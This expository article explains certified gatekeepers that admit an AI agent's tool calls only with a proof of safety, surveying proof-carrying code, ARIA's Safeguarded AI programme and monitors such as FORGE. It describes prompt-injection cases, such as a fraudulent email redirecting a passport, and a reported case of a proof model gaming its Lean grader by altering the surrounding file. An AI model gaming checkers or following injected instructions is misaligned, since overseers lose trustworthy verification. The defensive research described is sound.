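# Proof-carrying actions: certified gatekeepers and small trusted checkers for AI agents

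## What a certified gatekeeper is and where the idea comes from

A certified gatekeeper is a program that sits between an AI agent and the tools the agent can use, such as email, a bank account or a booking site. It runs a requested action only if the agent has attached a proof that the action meets a stated requirement. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, which is the agent's job, so a short program that people can inspect can constrain an agent that nobody fully understands. Computer scientists worked out the main idea in the 1990s for programs rather than agents. In the 2020s, AI safety researchers adopted it to get guarantees about systems whose inner workings they cannot read.

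*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives a worked example. A family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa, on terms that allow the passport to be sent only to the designated consulate. Partway through, the agent downloads its mail and finds a message, supposedly from the visa office, telling it to send the passport to another address. The agent believes the message, requests the action and attaches an attempted proof that the action respects the terms. The gatekeeper refuses because the address is not on the approved list, and a false statement has no valid proof. It does this without recognising the message as an attack. The agent also fails to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, because the terms require a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 and the hotel has none.

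The agent in this story is the *proposer*, the untrusted party that requests actions. Its request and the attached proof together form a *proof-carrying action*. The proof is one kind of *certificate*, data that lets a simple program confirm a claim without redoing the search that produced it. An action's *obligation* is the exact statement that must be proved before the action may run. The gatekeeper forms the obligation without the proposer's help, because the proposer could otherwise choose a statement that is easy to prove. To form it, the gatekeeper needs a *tool model*, a formal description of every effect a tool call might have, such as a fee added to the price of a booking. The *checker* is the part of the gatekeeper that decides whether the certificate establishes the obligation.

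A gatekeeper is *sound* if it admits no unsafe action and *complete* if it refuses no safe one. A gatekeeper that refuses everything is sound but useless. Designers in this tradition insist on soundness and give up some completeness, because the gatekeeper must refuse even a safe action if the agent cannot find a proof for it. The *trusted computing base* is everything that has to be right for the guarantee to hold, including the checker, the tool models, the written requirement and the underlying hardware. The main attraction of the design is that the proposer is not part of this base.

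### Why checking can be easy when finding is hard

To show that 8,051 is not prime, someone starting from scratch might try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would fail with twenty-two primes before reaching 83, which works. Anyone who already has the pair 83 and 97 only needs to multiply them. It doesn't matter where the pair came from, because a wrong pair would give the wrong product, which would leave the claim unproved but wouldn't show that it is false. Ciliberto and colleagues compare the gatekeeper's work to checking a solved puzzle. The comparison is fair because the gatekeeper can also check an answer without having to find it or trust its source.

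Some algorithms return, along with each answer, a certificate that this particular answer is right. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) know of more than a hundred such algorithms and present more than a dozen in their survey, *Certifying Algorithms*. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and adds that 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. A reader can check that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The reader doesn't need to know how the program found the 4 and the 5.

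The survey's history of a software library called LEDA shows why certification is useful. In 1991 its developers added a test for whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. The algorithm was well known and correct, but in 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, together with such a drawing. They needed some days to find the bug. They then changed the program to justify both answers, with a layout when the answer is yes and one of two known forbidden patterns when it is no. A theorem guarantees that every network that can't be drawn without crossing lines contains one of those patterns, but a user only needs to understand why finding a pattern rules out such a drawing.

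McConnell and colleagues concede that for many problems nobody yet knows a good certificate. Whether finding a solution is harder in general than checking one is roughly the P versus NP problem, which remains open. Engineers therefore take advantage of easier checking where they find it, but they can't assume it for every problem.

### Proof-carrying code

The certified gatekeeper descends directly from work on operating systems. The kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices, can work faster if applications install small pieces of their own code inside it, but bad code there can corrupt the whole machine. The existing remedies were to interpret the foreign code step by step, insert extra checks into it, or require a safe programming language. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed instead that the code come with a proof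 of its own safety.

The procedure begins with the kernel's designer, who publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a procedure for turning any program into a logical formula, a set of rules for proving such formulas, and a precondition that states what the kernel guarantees at the moment it calls the code. In Necula and Lee's running example the kernel keeps a table in which each process owns two words of memory, a tag and a data word. A process may read both, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel calls the process's code with the address of the tag in a processor register, r0, and the data word sits 8 bytes further on. Leaving aside a technicality about 64-bit arithmetic, the precondition is

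rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8)),

where rd(a) means that it is safe to read address a, and wr(a) that it is safe to write there.

The code's author then computes the formula by working backwards from the last instruction. Write VC(i) for what must be true just before instruction i if the rest of the program is to run safely. If instruction i reads address a, then VC(i) is rd(a) together with VC(i + 1), adjusted for the value just loaded. If it writes to a, the condition is wr(a) together with the adjusted VC(i + 1). A branch contributes both of its possible continuations, each under the test that leads to it. The program is safe if, for all starting values of the registers and memory,

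Pre ⇒ VC(0).

For a seven-instruction program that adds one to the data word when the tag permits, the formula simplifies to the condition that both words are readable and, if the tag is not zero, the data word is writable. This follows quickly from the precondition, and a simple theorem prover found the proof automatically.

The author ships the machine code and the proof together. The kernel recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks the proof against it. If someone alters the code, the formula almost always changes and the old proof no longer fits. If someone alters both and the check still succeeds, the altered code also obeys the policy, so the kernel can still run it. Once the proof passes, the code runs at full speed with no further checks.

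Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small routines that check each packet arriving from a network to determine whether it should go to an application. They wrote four by hand in assembly language for a 175 MHz DEC Alpha workstation. The policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and to write only to the scratch area. It also allowed only forward jumps, which guarantees that the filter finishes.

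| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size of code, proof and symbol table (bytes) | Time to check the proof (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code they certified, and the checker was about five pages of C. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no help, at least two thousand times as long as checking one. The certified filters ran about ten times as fast as filters under the standard interpreter and about 25% faster than filters with inserted checks. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter and after 28,000 compared with the inserted checks.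 On the university network where Necula and Lee recorded their traffic, that many packets arrived in roughly one second and half a minute, respectively.

These numbers are good, but the task was narrow. The filters contain no loops, the longest has 47 instructions, and the property is a simple one about memory. Necula and Lee themselves regarded the prover as a toy. It sometimes got stuck until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic, and they named the automation of proofs as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. The experiment showed that checking can be fast and the checker small, but not whether anyone could find proofs for more ambitious claims with a reasonable amount of effort.

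*Proof-Carrying Code*, a follow-up by Necula presented in January 1997, dealt with loops. Whoever writes the code supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds each time execution returns to the top of the loop, and proves that one pass through the loop preserves it. The proof then works however long the loop runs. An AI agent works in a similar loop, in which it acts, looks at the result, and acts again. The same reasoning applies there. If the starting state is safe and every permitted action preserves safety, then every state the agent reaches is safe, however many actions it takes.

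Necula also explained what a proof offers that a digital signature cannot. A signature shows who produced the code, but even trusted people make mistakes or act in bad faith. With a proof, the host relies only on the checking program and on the soundness of its own safety policy. That policy includes the procedure that writes the formula to be proved, and a mistake there would leave the host with a valid proof of the wrong statement.

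### Requests that carry proofs

Proof-carrying code certifies a program once, after which the program may run many times. An agent makes separate requests, and each one needs its own justification. *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) applies the idea to requests for access. In its example, Alice wants to read a file called foo on Bob's server. Bob publishes the relevant assumptions: he trusts Charlie to say which cryptographic key belongs to whom, he knows Charlie's key, and he lets Alice read foo. Alice sends her signed request, a certificate in which Charlie confirms her key, and a proof that Bob's assumptions permit the request. The proof uses Charlie's signature to show that the key is Alice's, her signature to show that the request is hers, and Bob's rule to show that she may read the file. Bob's server verifies the two signatures and each step of the proof.

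Earlier systems had used logics simple enough for the server to work out the answer alone. Appel and Felten wanted each application to be free to define its own notions of delegation, groups and expiry, which requires a richer logic in which no algorithm can find every proof. Checking a proof in that logic is still simple, so they left finding it to the person who wants the file. They acknowledged that a simpler logic makes it easier to establish that Alice can never reach some other file by any route. Bob's server can also include the current time among its assumptions, so a permission no longer supports a valid proof once it expires. In *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, Bauer, Schneider and Felten later built the approach, by then called proof-carrying authorization, into a working system for web pages.

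### The guaranteed safe AI framework

None of this early work concerned AI. The best-known restatement of the idea for AI is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It defines a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation grows. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including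 too much.

The world model is the main addition to the 1990s scheme. Without one, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, for example by showing that a dosing program never prints a number above 50. But people want to know whether the dose will harm a patient, which also depends on the patient. Necula and Lee's formal description of the processor was a world model in a sense, but a processor is easier to describe than a patient because people designed and documented it.

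Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on its own scale. For world models, level 0 means having none, level 1 is an opaque learned simulator, level 3 is a causal model fully audited by human experts, and level 4 is a model formally derived from physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications run from 0 to 7, where 7 would capture everything people might want in every context. The travel agreement, with its hand-written clauses about money, ratings and a passport, belongs at about level 3. Verifiers run from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that no human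 could follow.

This framework's verifier is easy to confuse with a gatekeeper's checker. The verifier produces the guarantee, so it searches for a proof as well as checking it, while the checker only checks.

The argument for certified gatekeepers is that testing cannot rule out failures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. A capable system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. Neither point shows that anyone can build a certified gatekeeper, and a British funding agency set out to investigate whether it is possible.

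### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that funds high-risk research in the United Kingdom. Its Safeguarded AI programme began under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the framework paper. TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported the programme's public announcement that April and its £59 million budget.

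The founding document is Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*. He sets out a workflow with several jobs for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Some models help human experts write the world model and the specification, and people audit every change. Another searches for proofs. A training loop shapes a further model into an autonomous system about which proofs are possible. A proof checker, itself formally verified, then examines a certificate for a statement of this form:

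for every set of conditions C in the family I, the probability that the system's behaviour starting from C is unsafe is at most p.

I is the family of all circumstances that the world model allows, and it may be infinite. If the certificate passes, the developers deploy the system. To illustrate what "unsafe" could mean, Dalrymple gives a bound of one in ten thousand on the probability that the system harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing.

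The technical plan was meant to support a political one. Dalrymple hoped for a worldwide scientific consensus that (1) developers could use frontier AI only inside systems with guarantees of this kind, (2) doing so would make the world safe enough for unrestricted superhuman agents in under fifteen years, and (3) it would meanwhile yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. Under those conditions, in a simplified game-theoretic model, the major players would find it in their interest to agree. A later edition of ARIA's thesis added ideas for international cooperation, such as joint working groups and shared funding.

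In November 2025 the programme changed direction. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous twelve months was more capable than he had expected. The programme had been about to choose a team to train specialised models for the workflow. He cancelled the competition because he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the same skills, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. The programme focused instead on its tools for modelling, specification and proof checking, and widened them to cover software and hardware.

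In a second cut, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems such as power grids and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity. It had worked on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, which proved wrong. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of real software and hardware. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

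In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely", and that the programme will work on making society more resilient instead. The £18 million once set aside for training models went to the tools. The new plan keeps the old principle that AI does the searching and the checker stays small and trusted.

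ARIA attributed the cancellation to the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement. Nobody at the agency reported that certificates had failed, so the cancellation doesn't show that the method doesn't work. But the cancelled strand would also have tried to train a network that carries a proven bound on harm and still outperforms uncertified rivals. The 2024 claim that this can be done has not been put to the test ARIA designed for it.

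### Certifying a system and certifying an action

The word "gatekeeper" has two meanings in this literature, and both appear in the 2024 thesis. In its opening summary, Dalrymple describes the gatekeeper as an AI that ensures an agent "only operates within agreed-upon safety guardrails", which sounds like something that monitors the agent while it works. Two pages later, he uses the word for an overall workflow for producing safe AI systems, which ends when the finished system is deployed.

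A system is certified before deployment. The proof is about the AI itself, usually a large neural network, and must cover everything the network might do under every modelled condition. This takes a lot of work, but the proof then bounds harm over the whole deployment, and the system can act without waiting for permission.

Each action is certified when the agent requests it. The proof covers only that action, such as one booking, one payment or one file operation, given what the gatekeeper knows about the current state. It makes no claim about the agent, which may be capable, confused or hostile, and which its owner may replace with a different model at any time. This leaves much less to prove. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a crash is easy to describe, but it is very hard to list every situation in which braking or steering could lead to one. A proof for a single manoeuvre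 doesn't need that list. However, every new action needs its own certificate, and the agent has to wait for each check. Risk can also accumulate across actions. If each certificate shows only that an action is unsafe with probability at most one in a million, the risk over a thousand actions can reach one in a thousand.

The two can also be combined. The black-box simplex architecture, one of the ways Dalrymple lists to obtain a certifiable system, checks every action before it runs. A verifier must confirm that, after the action, a simple backup controller could still very likely return everything to a safe state. If the confirmation fails or arrives too late, the backup takes over, and the previous step's proof has already shown that it can do this. A backup of this kind is a *fallback control*, a set of trusted routines that keep things safe when no requested action is approved. This gives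 a step-by-step inductive proof for the combined system, without any proof about the neural network inside it.

The following sections deal mainly with gatekeepers that check each action when an agent requests it. These gatekeepers don't need an international agreement or a network that anyone can verify, but the obligation must be right, because a checker will accept a valid proof of a badly chosen statement.

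## What must be proved before an action runs

Suppose the travel agency's agent wants to book a room for 1,050 EUR. What it has to prove depends on what the family and the agency agreed, what effects a booking can have, and how much of the current situation the agent can see. Ciliberto and colleagues describe each of these mathematically and build the proof obligation from the descriptions.

### States, constraint, tool models and view

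A *state* describes everything the agreement depends on at one instant. In the travel contract, this includes the money committed so far, everyone who has received the passport, the booked rooms, the hotel ratings, the progress of the visa application and the time. The *constraint*, written C, separates states that comply with the agreement from states that breach it. In the travel contract, C(s) holds in a state s if

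- spent(s) ≤ 2,000 EUR,
- disclosed(s) ⊆ {consulate}, and
- rating(h) ≥ 7 for every hotel h booked in s.

C is an *invariant*, a condition that must hold in every state the system passes through. The contract also has a goal, which is to have rooms confirmed for all three nights and the visa granted. The goal only has to hold when the agency collects its 300 EUR, which the gatekeeper keeps in custody until then.

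The figure spent(s) includes payments the agent has committed to, even if their receipts haven't arrived. A payment provider can charge the account as soon as it receives an instruction, before it sends confirmation. If the state recorded spending only when a receipt arrived, the agent could send several payments in the meantime that were affordable individually but not together. The payment tool therefore enters the maximum amount in a ledger before it sends the instruction. It keeps the entry even if the request times out, because the charge may still go through.

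The tool model for a tool T is a relation D_T(i, s, s′). It holds if a call with input i that starts in state s might pass through state s′. The model can be rough. It may include states that never occur in practice, but it must not leave out any that can. For a tool that sends document d to recipient r, Ciliberto and colleagues use

Sent(s) ⊆ Sent(s′) ⊆ Sent(s) ∪ {(d, r)},

where Sent is the set of disclosures so far. Nobody needs to know how the mail server works to write this down. It also covers a delivery that fails halfway, after r has already received part of the document.

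Other things can change while a call runs, and the model has to include them even though the tool doesn't cause them. How much this costs depends on what anyone can promise about the change:

| Example | What the tool model must include | What the agreement can do |
|---|---|---|
| A payment register that only the gatekeeper can edit | No outside changes | Rely on the register for later actions |
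| A log of a booking site's replies | New entries, with the old ones kept | Rely on facts about the past |
| Other people's withdrawals from a shared account | Every withdrawal up to their limit | Keep that much in reserve |
| A service that charges by the minute | The highest rate times the length of the call | Keep a margin and stop the service in time |
| A room held until a stated hour | The hold lasting until then | Finish, renew or release before it expires |
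| A flight that the airline may cancel | Both outcomes | Leave a compliant way to continue or stop after either |

Finally, View(s) is the part of the state the agent can see. In the travel contract, the agent sees all the records and messages but not the contents of the passport.

### The formula

For a tool T, an input i and a view v, the obligation is

The obligation Obl_T(i, v) holds exactly when, for every state s that satisfies C and has View(s) = v, there is at least one state s′ for which D_T(i, s, s′) holds, and every such s′ also satisfies C.

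In words, the call must have at least one modelled outcome in every compliant state the agent cannot rule out, and every such outcome must satisfy C. An "outcome" is any state the call might pass through, including its final state. The states s are those in which the contract is under way. The full version also covers changes that happen while the gatekeeper checks the proof.

Many obligations are easy to prove. To download mail, the agent needs only a one-line proof that an incoming message changes nothing about money, disclosures or bookings. The gatekeeper therefore admits the download that brings in the fraudulent message about the passport. To send the passport, the agent starts from a compliant state, in which only the consulate has received it. The worst modelled outcome adds one more recipient, so the obligation is true exactly when that recipient is the consulate.

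### A booking with fees and a hidden charge

In the original contract, the amount named in a booking already includes all fees. Suppose instead that the booking site adds a fee of up to 5%, that the agent has already committed 900 EUR, and that the hotel has a good enough rating. For a room with price p, the worst modelled outcome is a total of 900 + 1.05p, so the obligation comes down to

900 + 1.05p ≤ 2,000.

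At a price of 1,050 EUR, the total could reach 2,002.50 EUR, so the agent cannot produce a valid proof. A booking at 1,047 EUR passes because the total could reach only 1,999.35 EUR. The highest price that passes is 1,047.61 EUR.

Now suppose the account may also carry a pending charge of up to 100 EUR, which counts towards the budget. The agent cannot see the charge, so its proof has to work whether the charge is 0 or 100 EUR. The obligation becomes 900 + 100 + 1.05p ≤ 2,000, and the highest allowed price falls to 952.38 EUR. The room at 1,047 EUR no longer passes, even if there is no pending charge. If the gatekeeper showed the agent that the charge was 20 EUR, the limit would rise to 1,028.57 EUR.

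The condition C(s) in the formula helps the agent by letting it assume that the current state is compliant. With 1,950 EUR visibly committed, a pending charge of 80 EUR would mean that the family was already over budget. The agent can rule this out because the contract began in a compliant state and every step since has preserved compliance. Without C(s), the agent couldn't prove even that downloading mail is safe, because the proof would have to cover states already in breach.

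Hidden state can make a strict gatekeeper much more restrictive than it is here. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares several shields, which are filters that block unsafe actions, on tasks where the agent's perception makes mistakes. One shield requires safety in every state that the observations have not ruled out. On TaxiNet, a task based on steering an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images, this shield could not find any set of possible states from which it could guarantee safety. Shields that weighed the states by probability still allowed some useful behaviour, but gave a weaker guarantee. On CartPole, a standard balancing task where the observations locate the state well, the strict shield remained competitive. Looking many steps ahead, as these shields do, is more demanding than checking one call, but hidden state causes the same difficulty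 in both cases. A designer who wants a strict gatekeeper to be useful should show the agent as much of the state as confidentiality allows.

### Why there must be an outcome, and why the middle of a call counts

The clause requiring some modelled outcome prevents the agent from proving that an action is compliant merely because the model doesn't cover it. Suppose the model of the booking tool covers only prices in euros, and the agent requests a room priced in Swiss francs. The model then contains no outcome for this call, so it is trivially true that every modelled outcome complies. Without the extra clause, the agent could prove its obligation at once, and the real booking tool would then charge the account.

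The clause has a precedent in Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975). Under his "Law of the Excluded Miracle", no starting state can guarantee that a program ends in a state satisfying an impossible condition. For a choice between several guarded commands to guarantee an acceptable result, he likewise requires that at least one guard is true and that every command with a true guard leads to such a result.

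Designers can also use the clause to make an agent prove a condition before it uses a tool, by removing from the tool's model every starting state in which the condition fails. Ciliberto and colleagues protect the agency's fee this way. Their model of the settlement tool has outcomes only in states where the goal holds, so an agent that tries to claim the 300 EUR before the consulate has granted the visa cannot prove that its call has any outcome. But the clause doesn't guarantee that a call will succeed or even finish, because a timeout also counts as an outcome.

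The model has to cover the middle of a call because damage can happen there. Suppose a booking site reserves 1,200 EUR on the family's account and lowers the amount to 1,047 EUR once the hotel confirms. With 900 EUR already committed, the total is within budget before and after the call but goes over budget in between, reaching 2,100 EUR. A model that listed only final states would let the agent prove this call safe. The need is even clearer for disclosures, because a passport that reaches the wrong person stays disclosed whatever happens next. Some calls also never return, so they have effects but no final state.

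### Who writes the statement

If the agent writes the obligation, the gatekeeper can't safely check it by comparing its text with the text of the right one, because the meaning of a formula depends on the definitions and notation around it. Ciliberto and colleagues wrote their system in Lean, a language for definitions and proofs that a program can check, and Lean lets users define new notation. An agent that controls the surrounding file could add a macro that replaces the obligation with "True". It would then have a valid proof of a statement that looks right but has nothing to do with the requested call.

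Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, ran into this problem while training a model to write Lean proofs. Their automatic grader checked that each proof compiled and that the target theorem was still the intended one, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. At about training step 80, the pass rate rose sharply. When they tested the cheating model on 1,024 training problems, 97.6% of its proofs passed this grader, but only 27.9% passed a stricter check that parsed the whole file and looked for tricks. After they repaired the grader and resumed training from step 80, the resulting model passed the stricter check on 48.7% of the problems. The cheating model probably didn't "intend" anything in particular. Training rewarded whatever passed, and an agent whose tool calls depend on passing a checker would face similar pressure.

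The agent must not be able to change the statement it has to prove. *OEIS Open* (2026), an evaluation of how many mathematical conjectures language models can prove, keeps its own copy of each statement. It accepts a submission only if the submitted statement is identical to that copy in Lean's internal language, after Lean has expanded all notation. Only the source text of the proof leaves the agent's environment, so tampering with the software there does not affect the check. A gatekeeper can go further and build the statement directly in that internal language from the contract's fixed definitions. It must also run exactly the tool and input that appear in the statement. Otherwise, someone could change the recipient of an email after the check, and the valid proof would be about a different email from the one sent.

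### The weakest safe condition

Dijkstra's paper also supplies the idea behind the form of this obligation. Earlier methods gave sufficient conditions for a program not to produce a wrong result. Dijkstra wanted the condition on the starting state that is both necessary and sufficient for the program to finish with the right result, and called it the *weakest precondition*. If a one-line program sets m to x, and m should end up as the larger of x and y, the weakest precondition is x ≥ y. Requiring x ≥ y + 10 would also guarantee the right result, but it would exclude other starting states that lead to that result. Similarly, if only the budget matters and the agent sees the whole state, the weakest precondition for booking a room at 1,047 EUR with a fee of up to 5% is spent(s) ≤ 900.65 EUR.

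Ciliberto and colleagues adapt this to a single tool call by an agent with a limited view. Unlike Dijkstra, they don't require the call to finish, only that the state complies throughout. They define a *gate* as any rule that decides from the request and the view whether a call may run. A gate is safe if every call it admits has a modelled outcome, and only compliant ones, from every state the agent cannot rule out. This requirement on each call is exactly the obligation, so a short proof shows that a safe gate can only admit calls whose obligation is true. Any looser rule would admit some call that, according to the model, either might breach the contract or has no modelled outcome.

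This is a real advantage, but the result is relative to both the model and the current view. If the booking site actually never charges more than 3%, the room at 1,050 EUR would bring the total to at most 1,981.50 EUR, but the gatekeeper still refuses it because the model allows for 5%. A model that leaves out something dangerous is a separate and more serious problem. A gate that kept earlier views could sometimes rule out more states and admit more calls, although the designers can get the same effect by storing the relevant history in the state.

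In practice, the gatekeeper is stricter than the weakest safe condition. It can reject an action that meets that condition because the agent has not found a proof, and no general procedure can settle every statement that Lean can express.

Meeting the obligation also doesn't show that an action is a good decision. If the 900 EUR covered the first night, booking the second for 1,047 EUR could leave as little as 65 cents for the third. The agent can prove that this booking stays within the budget, but may then be unable to complete the trip.

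### Permission rules written in advance

Many existing safeguards instead use a policy engine, a program that checks each call against rules someone has written. For the family's budget, a natural rule is to cap each of the three nights at 600 EUR. The rule is safe, since 3 × 600 = 1,800, but it also forbids spending 900 EUR on the first night and 500 EUR on each of the others, which costs 1,900 EUR. An agent that proves each call can choose that plan.

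A better rule, "The price plus 5% must not exceed the money left", would remove this difference. It is the obligation itself, and a policy engine can evaluate it immediately. For simple arithmetic, per-call proofs add little beyond sparing someone the work of deriving the rule. They add more when the exact condition is hard to derive in advance, or when no program can decide it in general. Ciliberto and colleagues show that in the second case, every safe rule that a program can evaluate must refuse some call whose obligation is true. Permission rules also fit inside the per-call scheme. If someone proves once that a rule is safe, the agent can apply that proof to every call the rule admits and look for individual proofs for other calls.

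The usual rule languages are restricted so that a program can always reach a decision. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), uses a version of Datalog, a logic language whose queries can be answered in time polynomial in the amount of data. This ensures that the engine applies the rules as written, but someone must still argue that the rules prevent harm. *ToolGuardian* (2026), another rule-based system, gives the same warning about its own policies: "determinism is not the same as correctness".

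Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often rules go wrong when a language model extracts them from a written policy. Their program found structural defects in 36.7% of the candidate rules for an airline's customer service and 13.2% of those for a retailer's. For example, the instruction to authenticate users before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools needed for authentication, so no conversation could get past it. A proof-carrying design can fail in the same way if its contract contains such a mistake.

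With the defects repaired or removed, the share of state-changing calls that violated the policy in the airline test fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and each decision took microseconds. In a simulated bank, the rules also blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in one task, a user asked the agent to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself. The rule permitted payments only to parties that the user had named or had paid before, so it refused the legitimate payment as well as the fraudulent one. Per-call proofs might not do better here. If the contract contained the same requirement, the obligation would be false for both payments, and a more permissive contract would need some other way to distinguish a real bill from a forged one.

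A fixed rule may be enough to enforce a simple precondition. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes an agent that could use all its tools freely, except that a hard rule blocked it from writing data until a verification step had succeeded. None of its 467 write calls ran before verification, compared with 4.3% for the agent without the rule, and it completed about as many tasks (49% against 46%). Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet published a comparable trial of per-call proofs, so the case for such proofs rests on their generality.

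A third approach is to verify a plan before the agent carries it out. *Soteria* (2026) gives each tool a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition relating its inputs to its outputs. It also adds rules about the order of calls, such as looking up a reservation before cancelling it. Ciliberto and colleagues can also express rules about order, by including the relevant history in the state. But their agent doesn't have to commit to a whole plan and can change course after every result, which suits tasks such as arranging a trip, where a hotel may turn out to be full.

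### Judgements that no formula captures

The family wants a suitable hotel, and nobody can write suitability as a formula. The contract therefore specifies an *expert* to judge it, meaning a procedure that both parties fix when they sign. Here the expert is a specific language model with a specific prompt, which rates hotels from photos and reviews, but it could also be a vision model or a human reviewer. The agent consults the expert through a tool called *rate*. The tool's formal model covers every rating the expert might give and the period when the answer is still pending. The tool records the rating in the state, and the constraint refers only to this record.

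After the gatekeeper refuses the unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, the agent requests a rating for it and gets a 5. The agent asks again to try to get a higher rating, but the tool returns the recorded answer whenever the hotel and the evidence are the same, so the rating is still 5. The agent then requests a rating for the Hotel Aurora, gets an 8, and books that hotel for 900 EUR.

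Language models can give different answers to the same question, so keeping the first answer stops the agent from asking until it gets a favorable one. It also lets the agent prove that it is safe to ask again about a hotel it has already booked. If a new assessment could overwrite the old one, the hotel's rating might drop from 8 to 6 after the booking, and the state would breach the constraint.

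A proof that uses the rating establishes only that the agreed procedure returned at least 7. The hotel could still be bad, for example if it wrote its description to impress the model. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties try out a proposed expert on borderline and deliberately misleading cases, specify what evidence it receives, and agree on when new evidence justifies another assessment. They acknowledge that only testing can show how well this works.

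## The forms a certificate can take

In the travel contract, the agent attaches a formal proof to each request. Other designs attach a mathematical function, signed sensor readings, cryptographic data or a record of approvals, and some attach nothing because the gatekeeper can compute the answer itself. Many of their designers use the word "proof", but with different meanings. In some works a proof is a derivation, which shows that a statement follows from stated assumptions. In others it is an audit record, which shows what happened and who allowed it, and which can be flawless even if the action was harmful.

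### Rules the gatekeeper decides alone

In FORGE, the Datalog system from the previous section, a monitor keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, and agents attach nothing to their requests. The graph has an arrow from each event to every later event it may have influenced. One rule labels an event as tainted if it is an untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Similar rules label secrets and the events that depend on them, and a final rule blocks any external email with both labels. Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document that contains a hidden instruction, then reads a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. The monitor follows the arrows back from the email, finds both the document and the file, and blocks the email.

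According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect and the facts in the graph are accurate. A missing arrow could hide a leak, so FORGE draws too many rather than too few. It treats each message from a language model as depending on everything in the conversation history the model received. Under the email rule, an agent with both the document and the file in its history can't send even a harmless message outside the company.

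Such caution reduced both successful attacks and completed tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read. Adding FORGE to a prompt-based defence cut the rate of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. A conventional information-flow policy gave similar security, but agents completed only 33.2% of tasks when there was no attack. In a test of airline customer service, however, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with FORGE, perhaps because the agent receives an explanation of each refusal and can correct its request.

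David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, apply a similar approach to penetration testing, in which a client authorises an attack on its own systems to find their weaknesses. In their example, the agent may test the subdomains of example.com using only GET and HEAD requests, which ask a web server for information. It may make up to 10,000 requests and may report only to the operator's dashboard. The monitor admits an effect if

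- its target is in scope,
- the contract allows this kind of effect,
- the contract doesn't also forbid it,
- its cost plus the cost of everything admitted so far is within the budget, and
- any disclosure it declares goes to a permitted recipient.

A page within scope redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor allows the request that returned the redirect but blocks the agent from following it, because the new address is out of scope.

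David and colleagues have a Lean-checked proof that the effects the monitor admits satisfy the contract, whatever sequence an agent proposes. The proof is a short induction, because the monitor adds an effect only after checking it against the history so far. Since the proof covers every possible sequence, the agent doesn't need to prove anything about individual actions.

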